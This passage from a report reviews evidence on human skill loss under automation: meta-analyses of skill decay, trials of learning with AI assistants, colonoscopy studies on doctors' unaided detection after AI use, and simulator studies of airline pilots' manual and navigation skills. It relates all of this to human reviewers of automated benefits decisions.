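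Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they learn how a process behaves only by using what they know and seeing the results. Both claims apply to office work too. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. Bainbridge also saw that the loss of skill could be delayed, because the people monitoring automated plants at the time had once run them by hand and were relying on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would hardly ever have to step in.

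Parts of this argument don't fit a benefits office. Plant operators may have only minutes to act and need a feel for the current state of the process, so some came in up to half an hour before their shift. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on a case and look up the rules. But looking up the rule on family loans only helps a reviewer who suspects that there was a loan.

A much-cited 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues tried to estimate how fast unused skills fade, which Bainbridge had not done. It pooled 189 results from 53 articles, each comparing people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports that the average decline ranged from 0.01 standard deviations after less than a day to 1.40 after a year or more. A decline of one standard deviation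 would take an average person to about the 16th percentile of the group's original performance.

Tatel also gives a fuller breakdown, with slightly different figures at the two ends:

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
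| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 1 year | 3 | −1.27 |

The forgetting curve is uneven. People seem to have lost more in the first two weeks than others lost in three months, which makes little sense unless researchers used different tasks at different intervals. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. Those longer gaps matter most for an official who stopped handling cases when the system arrived.

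The average loss also varied by type of task. It was 1.15 standard deviations for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical ones, and 1.02 where researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 where they scored speed. Judging a claim is mental work in which accuracy matters, so it belongs to the group with the larger loss in both comparisons. But the "mental" tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which a volunteer learns far less deeply than an official with twenty years of casework has learned the rules.

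Later meta-analyses disagree about how steadily skill declines. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 results, all for skills with a physical component, such as surgical procedures. It estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months without practice. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, which is closer to office work. The average loss was a modest 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to how long the skills went unused. Tatel adds that people in that research lost less on tasks with many distinct steps than on simple ones, which would help a benefits office.

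Accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade offer a more direct comparison, although not a measured rate of skill loss. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that Lenharo (2026) describes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* Together, these findings make some skill loss among idle reviewers likely, but they can't be used to predict when a benefits official would stop being competent.

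### People who never did the work

The accountants had learned their trade before the software took it over, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

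According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the part of the quiz closest to a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group did better on those questions because they had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

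Scores seemed to depend heavily on how developers used the assistant. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the unaided group. Four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to find or check their errors had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions.

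The trial measured what people learned from at most 35 minutes of work on the tasks. They already knew how to program, and most had at least seven years' experience, so the trial can't show what happens to a trainee over several years. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a chat model far less capable than today's coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with agents, because people wouldn't have to think about what to ask.

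Unaided practice may also be hard to protect when AI is easily available. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a second pilot despite explicit warnings.

Cline, in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, makes a similar argument about law. Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by drafting documents that a senior lawyer then heavily corrects. Cline argues that someone who has written forty motions to dismiss a case has an instinct for them that reading forty good examples can't provide. If AI writes the first draft, the junior lawyer becomes a reviewer from the start, without the experience a reviewer needs. An experienced lawyer notices that a memo has left out a controlling precedent partly because they once made the same mistake and a senior colleague caught it.

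Cline, an AI governance lawyer, offers no measurements of junior lawyers' skill but does give a reason the problem might stay hidden. In an experiment with law students, AI improved the work of the weakest participants most, so a firm that looks only at finished work might not notice who has failed to learn. A benefits agency could make the same mistake with its trainees, and so could a hospital whose trainees learn colonoscopy with AI switched on.

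Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Nearly all also said that juniors take fewer basic questions to senior colleagues, because AI already answers them. Juniors still ask seniors about business rules, project conventions and larger design decisions. This could be a better use of the seniors' time, provided the juniors have understood the basics.

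### When help does less damage

AI assistance doesn't always leave people worse at working alone. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that would supply answers, and others with an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than students who had never had AI. The tutor group did about as well as those students, so the tutor avoided the harm but produced no measurable gain in what students could do alone.

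Other trials have found gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they stopped having access to it. The same review covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

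Tsipursky reports a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI system suggested replies during live conversations. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. They could see how each customer reacted to a reply, prompt feedback that a benefits official often lacks.

Research on older tools also gives some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. However, those students were still taking mathematics lessons. When an agency automates first decisions, its trainees no longer do that work, even with assistance, so they can't practise it unless someone sets them exercises.

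People also relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes a psychologist, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained over 11 days. Another investigator tested his own typing after 25 years without practice, and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies could not match their old performance immediately, but relearning took them less time than learning had. The studies involved very few people and simple physical skills, so they are weak evidence of how fast a benefits official would recover.

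If the pattern holds for casework, an agency with experienced officers could restore their skill with fairly little retraining, although the first claimants would get a reviewer who was out of practice unless the retraining came before the reviews. Recruits who have never decided a claim would have to learn the skill for the first time, so the agency loses this option as its experienced officers retire.

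### Is reviewing a separate skill?

Appellate judges review decisions in cases they didn't try, and some have never presided over a trial. They usually work from the written record, look mainly for legal errors and leave most findings of fact to the trial judge. If judges without trial experience can review decisions well, perhaps a benefits reviewer doesn't need years of deciding routine claims either.

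Cline accepts that producing a document and reviewing one use different mental processes, but concludes that people must produce documents before they review them. That difference could equally be a reason for reviewers to practise reviewing. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance also supports such practice, because it said that checking an algorithm can require different skills from making the decision.

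Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether developers could read code, explain the ideas behind it and find errors, without asking them to write any. Those who had worked without AI did better. In that experiment, at least, doing the work helped people to check it. But no group spent the same time practising finding errors in finished code, so the result doesn't show that producing work is the best preparation for reviewing it.

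Appellate judges also have advantages that a benefits reviewer may lack. Most practised law for years before their appointment. A trial judge has heard the witnesses and usually given reasons for the decision, and lawyers on each side point out what they think went wrong. The official reviewing the woman's refusal may have only a mismatch between two income figures and a short letter from her, and has to work out from these what the money was.

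## Did doctors get worse at working without AI?

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because clinics record how often each doctor finds precancerous growths. The doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for small growths on its lining called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

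Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that a patient's risk of developing bowel cancer between examinations is about 3% lower for each extra percentage point in their doctor's detection rate.

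Computer-aided detection is AI that analyses the camera's picture during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with the AI and 36.7% without it. Those trials measured what the AI adds while it is on. A few teams have since studied whether doctors who get used to it find less when it is off.

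### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Four clinics in Poland introduced computer-aided detection in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, doctors used the AI or worked without it depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The study excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI was introduced, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

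The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The detection rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. If the estimate that Altal and colleagues cite applied here, a lasting fall of six points would be associated with roughly a fifth more cancers diagnosed between examinations.

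Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. That would be a change in how the doctors worked rather than a loss of skill. The doctors had also lost little unaided practice, since they did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, compared with 795 before. It seems unlikely that people with decades of experience forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like while they were still regularly searching for them unaided. If the AI caused the fall, it probably did so by changing how they searched.

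### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been working faster.

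Withdrawal times would help settle this, because a doctor does most of the searching while slowly pulling the camera back out, and a hurried doctor finds less. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers this an important gap and thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after the adjustment.

The known differences between the patient groups would have opposite effects on the number of adenomas found. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger patients have fewer. Adjustment hardly changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 before adjustment. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so they could adjust only roughly for the reason for each colonoscopy.

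The fall was also uneven. Among the five women doctors, the detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the five women. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nobody's skill has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at those clinics.

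Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the AI was introduced (0.063) as before (0.062). These adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, because they are large or contain more abnormal tissue. But they are rare, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of almost half.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI, more than they found without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI, though that last difference wasn't statistically significant. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that the doctors had become less thorough and the AI made up for only part of it, in which case trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI would exaggerate its benefit. Zhou replies that one would first need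 to check, in each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had already got used to it.

In one of several letters responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have shifted their skill to other parts of the job. When a tool reliably does one part, people practise it less and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. That may be a reasonable way to run a clinic, but a patient who asks for a human review needs a reviewer with those abilities. The Polish study also did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else.

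Budzyń and Romańczyk had told a reporter that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. They and their colleague Mori are more careful in their reply, published alongside the letter from van de Sande and colleagues. They seem right to describe the study as designed to generate hypotheses and to say that better trials must establish whether the effect is genuine.

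### The Norwegian trial

Mori also worked on *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a trial that recruited 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 procedures.

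Six of the doctors were experienced and had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues expected the AI to raise detection in both groups and the improvement to last after they took the AI away.

Neither group performed as expected. The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on but showed no sign of keeping the gain afterwards. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, and did not find significantly fewer once it was gone. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 for the experienced group (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the inexperienced group (0.79 to 1.34).

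The inexperienced doctors' raw detection rate rose from 31.9% before the AI to 36.3% after it, mostly because the better detectors did a larger share of the procedures. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average starting rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. If every doctor had repeated their earlier rate, the group's rate would still have risen to about 35.8%.

A result of "no significant change" is also consistent with a fair amount of change. For the experienced doctors, who started at 28.3%, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. For the inexperienced doctors, it runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of nearly seven. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, while among the inexperienced three got worse, two got better and two stayed the same.

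Two other things could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. They were still learning, and their last phase came on average about a year and a half after their first, so ordinary progress might have offset any harm from the AI. Their patients in the last phase were also older than before, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make finding a polyp more likely. The odds ratios for the last phase are adjusted for differences between doctors but not for these differences between patients.

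### Can both results be right?

The two studies look contradictory, but they measured different things under different conditions.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma, confirmed in the laboratory | Any polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by the doctor | Any polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by the doctor |
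| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Rate with AI on | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| AI during that later period | In use on other days | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| Odds ratio, later against earlier unaided work | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI start to miss mainly tiny adenomas, only the Polish measure would show the decline.

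Timing may matter more. The Polish doctors used the AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit both results, but their trial can't confirm it. They never tested the doctors unaided during the months with AI, so nobody knows whether the doctors' unaided performance had dropped.

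It's also possible that the experienced Norwegians paid little attention to the AI. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used computer-aided detection. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the false alarms distracting and stopped using the system. Doctors who ignore the boxes on the screen gain nothing from them and have little reason to change how they search. Ignoring the AI would explain why the experienced group's results changed so little, but not why Polish doctors with even longer careers were affected. The evidence for this explanation is also limited to a small set of interviews from another country.

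The studies may also disagree less than they seem to. The intervals for the Polish doctors and the experienced Norwegians both include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall of about four percentage points for a doctor who starts at 28%. If the true effect were the same in both countries, the published intervals imply that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. With so few doctors in each study, that is weak evidence of a real difference.

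A Japanese study with more doctors and a longer follow-up, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found that detection without AI did not decline from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had installed the AI in half of its examination rooms, and Okumura and colleagues tracked detection in both kinds of room. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

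This is the best evidence against a lasting loss of skill, though only for doctors who keep using AI, since those in the study, like those in Poland, still used it in the other rooms. But the doctors could have improved over the three years for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single hospital, that the research team included developers of the system, and that none of the doctors were beginners.

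*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, questions whether the adenoma detection rate is still the right measure. It points to a table in which doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors working with it. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. Sicker patients may also have ended up in the rooms without AI, although Okumura and colleagues had matched the two groups. Either way, the question about the measure is useful, because a doctor's detection rate has probably predicted cancer by reflecting how thoroughly they inspected the bowel. A rate that AI has raised by pointing out tiny polyps may no longer predict it.

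### Where doctors look

If AI makes doctors search differently, their eye movements might show it. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues had 21 people, 10 of them novices, watch 29 short colonoscopy videos while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Everyone watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the AI's boxes on the screen and once without. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and the other twelve contained only false alarms from the AI.

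The AI marked polyps after a median of 1.2 seconds. Viewers took about 2.9 seconds to react and found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps, whether or not they could see the AI's boxes. With the AI on, they mistook normal tissue for a polyp in six videos instead of four. Their eyes also travelled about 7% less far across the screen, and about 11% less in the videos with no polyp. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear, which is efficient when the AI marks the polyp but could lead them to miss one it doesn't mark.

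Budzyń and colleagues cite this as a possible explanation for the fall in Poland. It's plausible, but Troya and colleagues measured people's eye movements while the AI was on, so their experiment doesn't show that the habit persists when the AI is off. The videos were also short, and the viewers weren't steering the camera.

Less eye movement isn't always worse. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slower eye movements with finding more adenomas, because the eye has to rest on a small growth for about a tenth of a second to register it. Where doctors look seems to matter more than how far their eyes travel. In a trial described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, doctors whose gaze was guided towards the edges of the screen by a tracking system found adenomas in 53.3% of patients,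 against 39.2% for doctors without the guidance, and took about the same time. If working with AI draws a doctor's eyes towards the middle of the screen, it could do real harm without any loss of knowledge, and retraining might reverse it quickly, but none of these studies tested that.

### Doctors who trained with AI

The doctors in Poland and Japan had learned to find polyps before the AI arrived. Only one study here followed trainees into unaided practice, and its results contradicted the worry that trainees who use AI never learn to find polyps themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six doctors from one Polish centre, three trained with computer-aided detection and three without. All six had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers compared each doctor's first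 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training.

Doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of their patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had trained without it. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%), and spent nearly a minute longer withdrawing the scope, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's frequent false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check every box the AI draws gets into the habit of looking closely, and may keep that habit when working without AI.

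Although the study included 6,000 patients, the result is weaker than it looks because it compared only three doctors who trained with the AI to three who didn't. Orzeszko and colleagues themselves cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36% and didn't improve after training. With that much variation, a five-point gap could easily come from which three people trained with the AI, or from who taught them. The trainees weren't assigned at random, and there is no record of how well they detected adenomas during training.

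Randomised trials give stronger evidence, but on a narrower question. Altal and colleagues combined five of them, with 3,158 patients, and found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected adenomas about 17% more often with AI than without. They warn that this doesn't show that training with AI produces more competent independent doctors. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' results, for example, improved with the AI and then returned to their earlier level.

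### What carries over to reviewing an AI's decision

Suppose an AI system examines the recording of a man's colonoscopy and reports that it is clear. His symptoms continue, so he asks for a doctor to review the recording. That doctor has to search for something the AI didn't mark, as the Polish doctors did on their days without AI. The hospital would still be using AI for everyone else, so the reviewer's situation would be closer to that of the Polish doctors than to that of the Norwegians, who had stopped using it.

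In other ways the reviewer's job is easier, because the man's symptoms are a reason to suspect a mistake and the doctor can pause and replay the recording. If the Polish doctors became less vigilant because they were used to AI help, a specific complaint might restore much of that vigilance, but it would help less if they no longer knew what to look for. The Polish study can't separate these two explanations, because it counted what doctors found in different patients and didn't test them on the same images with known adenomas.

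The biggest difference from a benefits agency that automates its first decisions is that these doctors kept doing colonoscopies. Even with the AI on, they steered the camera, watched the screen and decided what to remove, whereas the agency takes the whole case away from its officials. The reassuring results from Norway and Japan therefore don't show that officials would keep their skill after years without ordinary claims. The fall in Poland also isn't evidence that people lose skill through lack of practice, because these doctors were still getting plenty. If the fall was real, it is more worrying because three months of working with AI were enough to make very experienced doctors less effective on their own, even though their formal qualifications hadn't changed.

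Breast screening comes closer to removing the practice itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and diagnosis across medicine, with searches up to August 2026. Of its nine main studies, only the Polish one examined whether doctors keep their unaided skill, and Sánchez treats it as a signal, not as proof. But the review was selective, and those nine don't include the Norwegian or Japanese studies, so it may also have left out similar work in radiology or pathology.

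One of the nine is a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, in which AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Radiologists who read that many fewer mammograms would be a good group for testing whether lost practice lowers unaided accuracy. Sánchez reports how well the screening worked with AI, but not how well the same radiologists would read mammograms alone a few years later.

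## What happened to pilots' skills when autopilots did most of the flying?

Airline pilots have lost far more of their routine practice than the doctors in the colonoscopy studies. On a modern airliner, the crew can load the route into a computer before departure, and the automation can fly the plane from just after take-off until it lands. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimate that pilots use automated systems 90% of the time in flight. The estimate appears in the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit of how the FAA oversees pilot training, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

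Pilots are also easier to test than doctors. Researchers can give every pilot the same simulator flight with the automation switched off, whereas one group of doctors may have had harder patients than another.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the steps and picturing where the plane was. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots, who keep flying but leave much of the work to machines.

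Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues recruited 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each flew a simulated 747 into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out a problem.

The pilots first flew with the autopilot on. They then steered by hand while following the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Finally, they flew on "raw data", working out the steering from the basic instruments without the flight director. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes practised hand flying with the flight director on, but only two ever practised without it.

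During the arrival, the 16 pilots had a combined total of 144 courses, speeds and altitudes to follow in each condition. They missed 5 with the autopilot, 16 with the flight director and 13 on raw data. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on course, speed or altitude in this phase, and concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact but a little rusty. That seems fair, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

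The pilots also struggled when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route, and asked them to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune in a beacon, and 15 could fly to one. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

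The more serious errors happened when pilots failed to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Casner and colleagues don't think the pilots had forgotten how to use the beacons.

The researchers had also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, and then made three instruments fail. In the first two failures, the pilot's own instrument was wrong but others in the cockpit were correct. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

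| Hidden failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who identified the fault | What happened to the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

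Almost all the pilots noticed something was odd, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, 15 pilots triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the wings are about to lose lift. Eight of them set it off between four and 13 times each. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

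Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they got used to automation, so they may never have been good at diagnosing a broken instrument. The claim that they lost this skill depends on their own accounts of their early training and on the similar result from 1971, when researchers did test people before and after.

### Where pilots' thoughts went

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight in general or something else. They were thinking about something else 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they flew by hand following the flight director and 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw instrument data.

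Pilots whose minds wandered more were no worse at hand flying, but they made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Mind-wandering had a correlation of 0.76 with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed failure.

Automation is supposed to free pilots to concentrate on the progress of the flight. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who use it this way keep their navigation skills because they still work out where the plane is and what comes next, while pilots who let their thoughts drift lose those skills. The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because pilots who are weak at navigation may find it harder to stay interested. The study also had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation between drifting thoughts and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about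 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice or more active monitoring, but they aren't sure people can learn to keep their attention on a machine that hardly ever fails.

The navigation and failure tests are the better comparison for a benefits reviewer, because nothing in the job resembles holding a plane steady in the wind. The reviewer has to build a picture of a case from several sources and notice when one of them is wrong. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating such a picture of a flight is "flat-out intellectual work". An official who sees that two income figures conflict but never asks the claimant about them makes much the same mistake as a pilot who remarks on an odd altimeter reading but doesn't check the altimeter across the cockpit.

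A pilot can at least follow along while the computer navigates, which an official who sees only the disputed files can't do.

The FAA later paid for research into which thinking skills fade first. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of eight pilots: those who met the FAA's requirement for recent flying, those who had been away from flying for six to 12 months and those who had been away for one to two years. Gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed to decline more than predicting, planning and communicating. That is discouraging for reviewers, who spend much of their time gathering and combining information. Pilots also seemed especially likely to lose their knowledge of how the automated systems worked. But the groups were very small, and Lubold and colleagues think that time away from flying wasn't the only cause of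 the decline.

### Recent practice and long experience

In a larger experiment, precise hand flying did seem to depend on practice. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline in a simulator. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, and the pilots had to fly the approach on raw data in gusty wind, light rain and low cloud.

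Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a second analysis of the same flights, describe the four groups of pilots:

| Group | Landings in the past 30 days | Total flying hours | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

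Short-haul pilots flew much more accurately than long-haul pilots. Cockpit displays show how far a plane is from the ideal approach path in units called dots. In the most demanding part of the approach, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots off to the side, depending on how they steered, and long-haul pilots were 0.24 to 0.28 dots off. Long-haul pilots' vertical errors were also about twice as large. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

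However, the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots flew an A340 simulator. The A340 is less agile and over four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of practice from the effect of the aircraft.

Some of the long-haul pilots' errors were large enough to fail a licence test, which allows a deviation of at most one dot. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier analysis of 57 pilots by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, found that seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded that limit, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. All 57 had four simulator sessions a year, which evidently hadn't kept every captain up to standard.

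The apparent conflict between these results and Casner's finding that hand-eye skills held up may come from how each study measured skill. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying 300 feet from an altitude, while the German researchers measured precision throughout the approach. Pilots could become noticeably less precise without making many such large errors.

A senior benefits official who has moved away from casework could be in the same position as the long-haul captains, who had the most experience but little recent practice. Asking such officials whether they are still up to the job may not help. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres flown without automation. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA standard of 4, yet 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

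### How Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed

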